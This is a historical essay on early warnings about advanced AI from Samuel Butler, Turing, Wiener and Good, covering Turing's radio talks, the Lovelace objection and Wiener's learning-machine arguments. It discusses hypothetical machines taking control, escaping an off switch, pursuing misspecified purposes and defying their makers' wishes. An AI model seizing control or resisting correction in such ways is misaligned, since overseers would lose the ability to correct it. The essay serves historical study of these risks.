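# Early warnings about advanced AI from Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky, and how they were received

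## Who gave the early warnings, and what could computers do at the time?

Between 1950 and the 1980s, several founders of computing and artificial intelligence (AI) warned that highly capable machines might escape human control, pursue the wrong purpose or replace humanity. The best known are Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky. They differed considerably in what they expected and how much it worried them. Some of the ideas are older than electronic computers. The English writer Samuel Butler had published several of them by 1863.

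### The four authors

Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician who in 1936 described an abstract machine that could carry out any computation that fixed rules can specify. During the Second World War he worked on German naval ciphers at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and by 1950 he was at the University of Manchester, which had one of the first working computers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he argued that a digital computer might one day pass for a person in typed conversation. In 1951 he gave a talk for BBC radio in Manchester, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. The programme's regular panel included two of his Bletchley colleagues, Max Newman and Peter Hilton.

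Good (1916–2009) was a statistician who worked under Turing at Bletchley. During the war, he and Turing talked about chess-playing and learning machines with Donald Michie, who also worked there. Michie later led research at Edinburgh on machine intelligence, the usual British name for AI at the time. Good wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) while he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the nearby Atlas Computer Laboratory. The paper grew out of conference talks, one of them in October 1962.

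Wiener (1894–1964) spent his career as a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns led him to cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He knew Turing slightly, and they discussed cybernetics when Wiener visited England in 1947. His most direct warning about computers was *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a paper in the journal Science that discussed machines that learn.

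Minsky (1927–2016) belonged to a younger generation and helped to found the field of AI. In 1955 he, John McCarthy, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories proposed a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Historians usually date the field from that workshop, which took place in 1956. Minsky joined MIT's mathematics department, where Wiener worked, in 1958, and soon afterwards started an AI group at MIT with McCarthy. Turing had died before the workshop, and Wiener never belonged to the new field, so both warned about AI from outside it.

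### Computers from 1950 to 1970

Turing guessed that a computer would need a store of about a billion binary digits to play his conversation game well, and he expected such machines in about fifty years. He put the Manchester computer's store at about 165,000 binary digits, roughly 20 kilobytes, or one six-thousandth of what he thought the game required. Nearly all of that was on a magnetic drum, and the fast electronic part held about 10,000 digits. The computer carried out several hundred instructions a second.

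Ten years later a large commercial computer, the IBM 7090, held about 1.2 million bits in its main memory and did some 200,000 additions a second. The Control Data 7600, the fastest computer in the world in 1970, could hold about 35 million bits and did at least ten million operations a second. Speed had grown more than ten-thousandfold in twenty years, but the 7600 still had only about a thirtieth of the memory Turing had estimated would be needed.

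Turing thought programming was the harder problem, and there had been less progress on it. In 1950 he could report only that he had taught a simple "child machine" a few things by reward and punishment, using a method too unorthodox to count as a success. By 1960 programs had proved theorems in elementary logic, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM improved its play with experience. By 1970 a chess program from MIT had won tournament games against amateurs, and Terry Winograd, also at MIT, had a program that could hold a conversation in English, but only about a set of toy blocks. Those who spoke of machines taking control in these decades argued from principle, because no existing machine looked remotely able to do it. Readers who judged by the machines of the time had some reason not to worry.

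### Samuel Butler's machines

Turing mentions Butler (1835–1902) in his radio talk, as does Wiener in the Science paper. Butler sailed to New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep, and read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. He applied Darwin's theory to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a Christchurch newspaper that he signed "Cellarius".

Butler argues that machines, from the lever to the great steamships, had changed far faster than any plant or animal. He compares human use to natural selection, since people keep and copy the designs that serve them and the rest die out. He suspects clocks may die out this way once everyone carries a watch. He says the self-regulating parts that engineers keep adding will in time be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race", and concludes that people are building their own successors.

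Butler does not expect these successors to be cruel. They will need people to feed, repair and breed them, so they will treat people much as people treat horses and dogs. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, a newsletter post that reprints the letter, describes the successors as "hostile creatures", which is close to the opposite of what Butler wrote. He objects to people's loss of rank. More people every day spend their lives tending machines, he argues, and in the end the machines will hold "the real supremacy over the world". His remedy is "war to the death", with every machine destroyed. If this is impossible, he says, that proves the servitude has already begun.

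That last step is clever, but it does not follow. People could not give up farming without mass starvation, yet few would conclude that wheat governs them. Dependence on machines makes them hard to give up, but Butler infers from it that machines direct what people do, which is a separate claim.

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed its machines, and three chapters give the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so. The treatise adds competition, a mechanism the letter lacked. Anyone who fails to do his best for machinery falls behind those who do, and suffers for it, so each person goes on serving the machines whatever he thinks of the general result. In *The Book of the Machines*, the first of the three chapters, the writer says he fears no existing machine, only the rate at which machines are turning into something else. He considers the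 hope that human moral influence will keep them in check, but doubts that it will ever be safe to rely on "the moral sense of any machine".

The final chapter, *The Machines*, explains why nobody will resist. Most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better and cheaper food and clothing, and the change will be so gradual that "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly". The Erewhonian writer concedes that suddenly ending steam power would bring anarchy, but he prefers that suffering to bondage. He asks his country to destroy every mechanical improvement of the past three hundred years. After some bargaining, the Erewhonians destroy everything introduced in the past 271 years. Butler then gives one serious reply from the other side, which holds that machines are extra limbs and not a rival species. On this view, a spade lengthens the forearm, and man is a "machinate mammal"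 whose inventions belong to his own body.

Butler said he meant very little of this. In a letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the machine theory "obviously absurd" and said that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had put it into the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd claim plausible, and his hidden target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defends Christianity by arguing from analogies with nature. A month later, in the *Preface to Second Edition*, he again denied that he was laughing at Darwin and hinted that a different book was his example of the "specious misuse of analogy".

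Butler may have played the chapters down in the letter, since he was apologising to a man he admired. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, Butler had already argued the extra-limb view in his own voice in 1865, before *Erewhon*, and commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or to criticise it. He argued both sides within two years, so he seems to have been trying out an idea more than giving a warning. His writing is good evidence that the idea of a machine takeover was available in the 1860s, but not that a serious observer then believed in it. The argument isn't wrong just because Butler was joking. Its weak point, as he said himself, is the analogy, because machines in 1863 varied and improved only when people redesigned them.

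*Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, by Taylor and Dorin, traces the idea through later works by George Eliot in 1879, Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.* in 1920 and American magazine fiction. In a 1935 story by John W. Campbell, a people on a distant planet tell a thinking machine to make better versions of itself. The four scientists wrote for a public that already knew such plots, which probably made the warnings easier to understand and also easier to dismiss as fiction.

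### The Lovelace objection

People usually dismissed the warnings by citing a remark from the 1840s. Charles Babbage had designed a mechanical general-purpose computer, the Analytical Engine, which he never completed, and Ada Lovelace published long explanatory notes on it in 1843. In one of these, reprinted by the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it can do whatever people know how to order it to do. She was cautioning readers against exaggerated ideas of this particular machine. Later writers turned her remark into a general law, known as the Lovelace objection, that a computer can do only what its programmers have told it to do, though Turing pointed out that Lovelace had not used the word "only".

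The objection seemed to end the discussion because programmers in the 1950s knew from daily work that the machine followed its instructions exactly, and that when something went wrong the fault was usually in the instructions. If that is all there is to computing, a machine cannot have better ideas than its makers or turn against them.

The argument is reassuring because it assumes that programmers know what their computers will do. That does not follow from the fact that a computer's behaviour is determined by its program and inputs. Turing blamed a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. He wrote that machines surprised him "with great frequency", but admitted that this was often because he had calculated carelessly, and that a critic would give the machine no credit for it. He also described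 a small program of his on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to work out from its answers how it would reply to a number not yet tried. This shows that even a small program can baffle an observer, but not that it would baffle the person who wrote it.

His better reply concerns learning machines, which change how they make choices based on past results. Turing explains the apparent contradiction of a machine changing its own rules by saying that some rules stay fixed and govern changes in the others, and he compares this arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. The teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what happens inside it. "It does only what we told it" is then little comfort, because people told the machine how to learn, and what it learned also depends on its experience.

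This removes a general reason for thinking that learning machines could not be dangerous, though it does not show that they are. The objection never applied to warnings about people giving a machine the wrong instructions, because the machine then does harm by following them exactly.

### Five separate claims

The phrase "early warning" covers at least five claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

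- Machines will surpass people in intellectual ability. This is a forecast about capability, and a person can welcome it.
- Machines will take control, in the sense that they come to hold the deciding power over human affairs. Greater ability might lead to this, but does not have to; people already use chess programs that beat them.
- A misspecified purpose will do harm. The machine succeeds at the goal it has, and that goal differs from what its users want. Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands* has robots under orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", who obey by interfering in every part of life.
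- People will abdicate, handing decisions to machines out of laziness, convenience or too much trust. This needs no superior machine. A mediocre one that people trust is enough.
- Improvement will run away once machines design better machines. This concerns speed, and bears on the rest mainly by leaving less time to correct mistakes.

Most of the dates below come from *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a post on the forum LessWrong that gives a timeline of such ideas up to 1993. Lukeprog calls the timeline incomplete, but leaving out Wiener is still a large omission, so the table adds him. The table also includes the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1949 described automata that build more complex automata.

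| Year | Author | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1863, 1872 | Butler | Surpass; take control; abdication |
| 1949 | Von Neumann | Runaway improvement |
| 1950 | Wiener | Abdication |
| 1951 | Turing | Surpass; take control |
| 1959 | Good | Runaway improvement; misspecified purpose |
| 1960 | Wiener | Misspecified purpose |
| 1965 | Good | Surpass; runaway improvement |
| 1970 | Good | Take control |
| 1984 | Minsky | Misspecified purpose |

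Butler wrote a lot about the speed of mechanical progress, but in his account people still design the machines, so the table does not list runaway improvement among his ideas. He also did not have the idea that people might give a machine the wrong purpose. A steam engine has no goal for its owner to get wrong, and this worry arose only with machines that people could set to win a game or a war.

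## What did Turing say would follow from thinking machines, and did he mean it as a warning?

Turing ended his 1951 radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, with a sentence predicting that machines would take control. Almost everything before it is about how to build a learning machine. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's papers as *The Essential Turing* (2004), says the talk was aimed at the commonplace "You cannot make a machine to think for you". On the programme, a panel discussed each guest's talk, so Turing had some reason to be provocative, which makes it harder to judge how seriously he meant the ending.

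### How to educate a machine

Turing concedes that ordinary machinery supports the common view that machines cannot think, because a commercial machine does one job over and over. He also answers an objection from logic. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent and sufficiently powerful logical system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Some people inferred that any machine for settling mathematical questions must fail on some that a mathematician could settle. Turing replies that this argument compares mathematicians, who make mistakes, with a machine that never does, and that mathematicians cannot avoid mistakes if they are sometimes to find an entirely new method. The machines he has in mind would also make mistakes, and would sometimes produce something new and interesting.

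He then asks what would show that such a machine could think. A sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any fixed range of tests, but repeating the same mistake would reveal its limits. A machine that could learn from experience would be more impressive. An experimenter could start with a fairly simple machine and choose experiences that made it develop quickly, a process Turing calls "education".

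A builder could cheat by picking experiences that merely assembled a structure he had planned beforehand, which Turing considered almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. He therefore split the work between two people. A schoolmaster would teach the machine but would not be allowed to know in any detail how it worked. A mechanic would maintain it, and if he suspected a fault he could restore it to an earlier state and ask for the lessons to be repeated, but he would not be allowed to teach. Since the machine would have no hands or feet and would not eat or smoke, it would spend most of its time on games such as chess, Go and perhaps bridge, and it would converse by typewriter.

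The machine's memory lists, in chronological order, every statement it has received or made and every move or card it has played. It also keeps "indexes of experiences". One index might record when each word had come up, and another the patterns of pieces that had appeared on parts of a Go board. When the machine has to choose, it looks up features of the present situation, finds what it did in similar situations, and checks whether the outcome was good or bad. If the precedents conflict, a crude rule such as following the majority will do at first. Later the machine could investigate and find a better rule itself.

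All this assumes that the machine can tell a good outcome from a bad one. Turing suggests giving the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time the machine would come to treat other conditions as desirable because they had regularly accompanied pleasure, and others as undesirable. It might find some signs of the schoolmaster's anger so ominous that he no longer had to "apply the cane".

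The last component is a random element, a tape of 0s and 1s in equal quantities that the machine uses to make choices. Turing says this would help with experiments. Suppose the experimenter fakes the tape at ten places so that the machine makes the choices he prefers. A machine with an unaltered tape has one chance in 2^10, or 1,024, of making the same ten choices by luck. About one such machine in 1,024, or perhaps more, should therefore develop as far as the faked one. Turing admits that he cannot make this estimate exact, because "degree of development" is a subjective idea and the faked machine might also have been lucky in its other choices.

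The design is a precursor of reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to obtain more reward. By the end of its schooling, the machine would have something like wants of its own, which its teacher could not inspect directly. Turing does not treat this as a hazard.

### From cleverness to control

In the final paragraph, Turing asks his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that such machines are possible and consider the consequences of building them. He expects great opposition, some of it religious (he mentions Galileo) and some from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thinks the intellectuals are probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were trying to say.

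Turing then predicted, in a passage of about seventy words, that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could talk to each other "to sharpen their wits", so he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

At most, Turing's premises show that the machines would be cleverer than people. They don't show that the machines would take control, and he gives no reason why the machines would want it. The two keys make this omission more noticeable. A machine that had learned to like some things and dislike others might find control useful for getting what it liked. Control would then be an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps achieve another. Turing had the parts of that argument in the same talk but did not put them together.

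Turing may have meant the reference to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* to explain how machines would take control. If he meant the comparison literally, he was predicting that people would give up control, and the machines' motives would hardly matter. But his points that machines do not die and can train one another have little to do with Butler's story, and suggest a more active rival. He wrote too little to settle which he had in mind.

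In the talk, Turing also does not explain why the machines would improve so quickly, and he does not describe them designing better machines. He had mentioned in the 1950 paper that a machine might help make up its own programs, and in a January 1952 broadcast he said he hoped for "a sort of snowball effect", in which each thing a machine learned made the next easier to learn. That is a reason to expect learning to speed up, but he offered it as a hope about teaching and did not connect it with control.

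Turing also gives his listeners no advice on how to respond. He proposes no safeguards, such as limits on what the machines may do, and he does not tell anyone to stop building them.

### Losing first place

Turing had already discussed people's dislike of the idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where one of the nine objections he answers is the "heads in the sand" objection. It holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so people should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He comments that people like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like this superiority to be necessary, because then they could not lose their "commanding position". He expects the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do. He does not consider the argument substantial enough to refute and writes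 that "consolation would be more appropriate", suggesting that people look for it in the transmigration of souls.

This is a fair reply to the objection, because dreading thinking machines is no evidence that machines cannot think. But it answers only people who treat their fear as a reason for disbelief. Turing offers nothing but the joke to someone who is frightened because they accept that machines will think, and he never says that the consequences would be good.

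The same paper contains a remark that bears on control more directly than the joke does. Turing wants his conversation test to allow for a machine that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates, because their method was "largely experimental". He mentions this in passing, while defining which machines may take part.

Turing said more in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July. It was the second of five talks on computers by different speakers. In most of it, he argued from universality, the principle that a digital computer can imitate any rival calculating machine if it has enough storage and speed and somebody can write the program. If a brain is a machine whose behaviour one could in principle calculate, then a computer can imitate a brain. Turing listed the assumptions a critic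 might reject, and cited the physicist Arthur Eddington's argument that quantum mechanics rules out such calculations even in theory. He estimated that imitating a brain would need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. He thought writing the program would be harder, and compared it to trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars while on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to put on it.

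Near the end, Turing turns to what he calls the irrational arguments against thinking machines. He says many people oppose the idea simply because they do not like it, and he can see why. If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he says they would "as a species, feel greatly humbled".

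Turing argues that an off switch could preserve human control and still leave people in second place, and the harm he describes here is to their pride. He does not say that the switch would fail, or consider whether a machine cleverer than its operators might prevent them from using it.

Turing does, however, use the word "danger". He says that pigs or rats could in theory supersede humanity too, but nobody worries because people have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer. He considers the danger from machines much closer, and says that if it comes at all, it will almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He calls this "remote but not astronomically remote" and says that it "can give us anxiety". He then refuses to offer the usual reassurance that some human characteristic will always be beyond machines. He asks only that nobody put great effort into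 giving them human bodies, which he thinks would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers. He ends by recommending that people try to build a thinking machine, because the attempt should help them find out how they themselves think.

### Was he joking?

Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing's, remembered hearing him read parts of the 1950 paper aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". Gandy, whom Copeland quotes in an introduction to the paper, thought Turing had written it quickly and with enjoyment. He believed Turing intended it more as "propaganda" to persuade philosophers and scientists that computers were capable of intelligent behaviour than as a deep contribution to philosophy.

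Gandy's account is good evidence about the 1950 paper, which is full of jokes, but weaker evidence about the takeover prediction, which is not in that paper. Gandy did not say which passages made Turing giggle, and people can giggle at things they believe. If Turing was writing propaganda for machine intelligence, he had little to gain from telling the public that machines would end up in charge.

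Bernardo Gonçalves, a historian and philosopher of computing, has made the fullest case that Turing was being ironic. *Irony with a Point* (2023) argues that the takeover passages satirize intellectuals who guard their own position. Gonçalves's best evidence is that Turing kept returning to these people. In a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing divided those who would work with the new computer into "masters", who plan its instructions, and "servants", who feed it cards. He expected the machine to take over the work of both. He said the masters might refuse to let it and protect their jobs with mystery and "well chosen gibberish", which he called a very real danger. In a 1948 report he wrote that intellectual people were unwilling to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, and had more to lose than others. His 1951 talk again described intellectuals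 afraid for their jobs.

In November 1946, a few months before Turing's 1947 lecture, the press began to write about "electronic brains" after a speech by Lord Mountbatten. Two senior scientists wrote to The Times to calm the excitement. Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist, objected to the term and raised what amounts to the Lovelace objection. Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and the director of Turing's laboratory, wrote that the machines would in no way replace thought. Gonçalves reads the lecture as a challenge to both men, probably correctly.

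He also argues that Turing had a utopia in mind, in which individuals would bring up learning machines as they bring up children, and power would be more evenly spread because the machines would surpass the intellectuals. The evidence for this is thin. It includes a remark, recalled by Max Newman, in which Turing imagined proud owners repeating the funny thing their machine had said that morning. Turing could therefore picture machines in private homes, but in the 1951 talk he says that the machines will take control, which does not obviously fit with sharing power among people.

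The satirical reading also fits *A Heretical Theory* much better than the May 1951 talk. *A Heretical Theory* mentions the intellectuals and their jobs in the same paragraph as the takeover. In the May talk, Turing speaks of "we" and of the species, and the comparison with pigs and rats makes sense only if everyone is at risk of losing their place. What he said there is nearly the opposite of Gonçalves's claim that he wanted to humble a class of people more than the human race.

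Copeland describes the ending of *A Heretical Theory* as "comic-strip stuff", though he thinks it shows how well Turing grasped the potential of computers when the existing ones could do very little. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who also works on Turing, calls Turing's attitude "gentle mockery" with a serious edge, and thinks he seemed almost to welcome the humbling. Turing's biographer, Andrew Hodges, saw something of Frankenstein in him, "the proud irresponsibility of pure science". Later writers on AI risk often shorten the passage when they quote it, and generally take it at face value.

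These readings disagree less than they appear to, because Turing could be ironic about people's reactions and still sincere in his forecast. Gonçalves himself thinks that Turing believed in the machines he described. In a lecture to mathematicians, a report for a government laboratory, a philosophy journal and two radio talks, Turing said that machines could rival or surpass human intellect, and there is no evidence that he privately thought otherwise. In May 1951 he put a cautious time limit on the danger, which would be odd if he were joking. He made the stronger claim, that machines would take control, only once in these words, and he made it conditional on an assumption.

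There is much less support for calling it a warning, if a warning is meant to make people act differently. In the 1950 paper Turing wrote that "we may hope" machines will eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields, and he was trying to teach a machine himself. Denis Williams, who knew him at Cambridge, said that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Turing most likely believed the forecast, found other people's distress about it funny, and saw no need to act on it in 1951.

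### Jefferson and the newspapers

Turing's most persistent public opponent was Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester. In a London lecture on 9 June 1949, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*, Jefferson refused to accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. According to Gonçalves, he also told his audience that the idea of thinking like machines suited "certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and eroded the religious beliefs that supported good conduct.

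The Times reported the lecture the next day and then got a reply from Turing. He told the reporter that what people had seen so far was "only a foretaste of what is to come", and that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field the human intellect covers and eventually compete on equal terms. He would not rule out even sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

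Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk at Downside Abbey, quickly replied in a letter to The Times, urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He wrote that even materialists would feel they had to guard themselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians", against machines that might prove hostile. This was two years before Turing used *Erewhon* on the radio. Trethowan seems to have been more worried about people than about machines, since he asked how far the country's rulers might come to share Turing's opinions. The British Medical Journal printed Jefferson's lecture with an editorial that said of the sonnet remark, "Probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously". People were therefore unsure of Turing's tone before either of the 1951 talks. Newman, who had brought Turing to Manchester, published a note in the same issue to calm the argument. He suggested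 first asking whether a machine could imitate anything at all that deserved to be called thought, and looking for it within mathematics.

Turing answered Jefferson in the 1950 paper. He argued that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, then the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. In practice people judge by conversation, as examiners do when they question a student to find out whether he understands a subject or has learned it by rote. Turing imagined a machine defending the wording of its sonnet under such questioning, and doubted that Jefferson would still call the performance an easy contrivance.

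The reply is strong, but this quarrel had little to do with danger. Even if Jefferson was right that no machine would ever feel anything, a machine might still plan better than people and come to decide things for them. Both sides argued over whether machines could really think and said almost nothing about the consequences.

### The 1952 discussion

The BBC brought the two men together in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion recorded on 10 January 1952 and broadcast on 14 and 23 January. Newman also took part, and the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite chaired. Nobody mentioned machines taking control, although Turing had predicted it on the radio the year before.

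Braithwaite and Turing came close to the step missing from Turing's argument. Braithwaite said that people learn from experience in general because their appetites and desires direct their attention. A machine that learned as widely as a person would probably need similar "springs of action". He thought it might also need a kind of emotional apparatus, to take over when its surroundings became too different from what would satisfy it. Turing replied that he did not envisage teaching a machine to "throw temperamental scenes", but he thought such effects were likely to appear as a by-product of genuine teaching, and that people would be more interested in curbing them than in encouraging them. He was predicting that training would produce behaviour nobody had asked for and that the trainers would have to restrain it. But he was talking about tantrums, and Braithwaite soon ruled that a machine's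 appetites were outside the day's subject.

Jefferson wanted to see a machine reject a problem because the problem offended it. He estimated that the human brain had at least ten thousand million nerve cells, equivalent to at least 20,000 of Turing's machines, and said that even combining that many would produce something too logical to resemble human thought. He closed by calling man an "old slow coach" but still the one with the ideas. Newman, who was mostly on Turing's side, complained that too much of the argument concerned hypothetical machines. He thought it most unlikely that engineers could ever make computers more than a thousand or two times faster, but they had far exceeded that limit by 1970.

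Newman also asked how long it would be before a machine had any chance in Turing's conversation test with no questions barred, and Turing said at least a hundred years. In his 1950 paper he had forecast fifty years, but for an easier test, which required only that average questioners fail to identify the machine at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes.

Turing's mother, Sara, reports in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter in the reissue of her biography of him, that her non-expert friends found the discussion most amusing and could mostly follow it. Turing was less pleased, and in a letter that Gonçalves quotes, he called Jefferson "rather disappointing". The police had begun a case against him over a homosexual relationship, then a crime in Britain, and he feared that people would use the case to discredit his ideas. He expressed this fear as a syllogism: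 "Turing believes machines think. Turing lies with men. Therefore machines do not think." He did not defend thinking machines in the media again before his death in 1954.

### Who could read the talks?

Few people could check what Turing had said on the radio. The Third Programme broadcast only in the evening and expected listeners to choose the items that interested them, and no recording of his voice is known to survive. A contributor to the mathematics site The Aperiodical (2018) had hoped to play a recording in an exhibition but had to use the script of the May talk, and was surprised by how clear and current it seemed.

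The typescripts went to King's College, Cambridge, with Turing's other papers. *A Heretical Theory* appeared in 1959 in the first edition of Sara Turing's biography of her son, with some errors, according to Copeland, who published a corrected version in 1999. A journal that printed it in 1996 called it posthumous, which could suggest that it had not been published before. Copeland's 1999 volume also contained the first printing of both the May talk and the 1952 discussion. For most of the Cold War, a reader could therefore find the takeover prediction only in Sara Turing's biography, and the passage about turning off the power was not in print. The 1950 paper was available throughout, but in it Turing had offered only consolation.

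## What dangers did Wiener see in machines that learn?

Turing predicted on the radio that machines would take control but didn't call for action, whereas Wiener wanted people to act. Between 1947 and his death in 1964, Wiener addressed scientists, a union leader, business managers and newspaper readers, and his warning changed. At first he worried mainly about what employers and governments would do with automatic machinery. By 1960 he thought that machines that learn could be dangerous even when their owners meant well. In the last months of his life he again put most of the blame on people, because he expected them to hand decisions over to machines to save themselves trouble.

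### Jobs first, then wishes

In January 1947 the Atlantic Monthly printed a letter in which Wiener refused to send an aircraft company's researcher a paper on controlled missiles. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he wrote, a scientist could no longer treat giving out information as an innocent act. He took the same attitude to automatic factories. In a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he said they turned Samuel Butler's idea of the dominance of the machines into "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem". He thought the human race was about to acquire mechanical slaves, and that workers would have to compete with them in the labour market. In a 1949 letter he told Walter Reuther, president of the American auto workers' union (UAW), that he had long been interested in the problem and thought the consequences very great.

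That same year the New York Times asked Wiener for an article on the coming machine age. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) recounts that the Sunday editor disliked the first draft and asked for another. The Times then wanted the first draft back so that it could combine the two, but Wiener was in Mexico by then and gave up. The second draft lay in MIT's archives until an independent scholar found it in December 2012.

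Most of what Markoff printed from the essay concerns jobs. Wiener expected the new machines to replace human judgement at all but fairly high levels, until a routine factory worker was "not worth hiring at any price". If employers went on valuing people only by the work they did, the result would be an industrial revolution "of unmitigated cruelty". Near the end he warns that machines will do what people ask, which may differ from what people ought to have asked. He illustrates this with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money on a magic paw and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener adds that any independence people give to a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He had therefore worked out the argument about misspecified purposes ten years before he gave the lecture that made it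 known, though this version was not published until 2013.

Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) brought the social fears to a wide public. Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint, says that Wiener devoted the first edition to a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings", and that the 1954 revision is more philosophical and less blunt. In the revision, Wiener still calls the automatic machine the "precise economic equivalent of slave labor". He argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions, and so he expected unemployment far worse than in the depression of the 1930s. He thought the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established, or less than five if another major war came.

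No such depression followed, and the automatic factory took much longer to arrive than he expected. By 1954 Wiener had become a little more hopeful, after two large meetings with business managers who seemed aware of the danger. Time's *Come the Revolution* describes a management society's dinner in Manhattan around 1950, where he was guest of honour and gave what the magazine called his "standard warning" that automatic factories might come into use too quickly.

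Wiener also discusses the governing machine, or *machine à gouverner*, that Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, imagined in his December 1948 review of *Cybernetics* in Le Monde. It would gather information on production, markets and opinion and work out the best policy, which would make the state the best-informed player in every contest with its citizens. Wiener answered that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared that a group of people would use it to control everyone else, or that leaders would govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had thought of them. He considered an army or a corporation that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" to be a machine already, and just as likely to give a bad answer to a bad question.

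### The calm essay

Wiener was much less alarmed in "The Future of Automatic Machinery", which he wrote in the early 1950s. Samuel (1981), who wrote the IBM checkers program, commented on the paper for the editor of Wiener's collected works and dated Wiener's "complacency" to 1952. In the passages that Samuel quotes, Wiener says that machines are much less organised than the human body and that their dangers "are not those of an independent will and purpose". He says the machines merely embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings". He saw no reason why the age of the machine should not be one of great prosperity and culture, as long as people put themselves before their means of production.

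Samuel contrasts this with Wiener's 1960 paper in Science, and thinks Wiener later became obsessed with danger. But Wiener's view on whether machines have a will hardly changed. The 1960 paper doesn't say they have one either, and the disasters it describes come from machines that carry out human instructions too well, which is one way of embodying human stupidity. He came closer to imagining a hostile machine in 1949, when he wrote that the genie would not go back into the bottle willingly.

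Wiener's opinion of what machines could do changed during the 1950s. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he had written that it was too early for a chess machine that learned. By the end of the decade, Arthur Samuel's checkers program was learning from play and beating Samuel. Samuel thought Wiener's later fears were excessive, but his program was the best evidence for them.

### How a learning machine surprises its maker

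Wiener's Science paper came from a lecture he gave on 27 December 1959 at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago. He began with a popular form of the Lovelace objection. People inferred from it that humans could always interfere with a machine, so they dismissed the danger. Wiener replied that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

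His book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), based partly on lectures at Yale, explains the mechanism more fully. In his definition, a system learns if it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some method and adjusts that method to do better by a criterion of good performance. A checkers or chess program scores each legal move on a few features, such as how many squares the player commands, how freely the pieces can move and how many pieces are left. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and plays the move with the highest total. A program that never changes its weights has a rigid style, and a trick that beats it once will always beat it. A learning program stops from time to time to search the record of past games for the weights that best fit the games it won.

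Wiener mentions weights of 9, 4 and 4 for command, mobility and pieces, and 10, 3 and 2 as an alternative. In an invented example, move A scores 5, 2 and 1 on these features and move B scores 4, 4 and 2. Under the weights 9, 4 and 4, A totals 57 and B totals 60, so the program plays B. If a run of games shifts the weights to 10, 3 and 2, A totals 58 and B totals 56, so it plays A. The programmer wrote every rule, but he cannot say which move the program will choose next month without knowing which games it will play before then.

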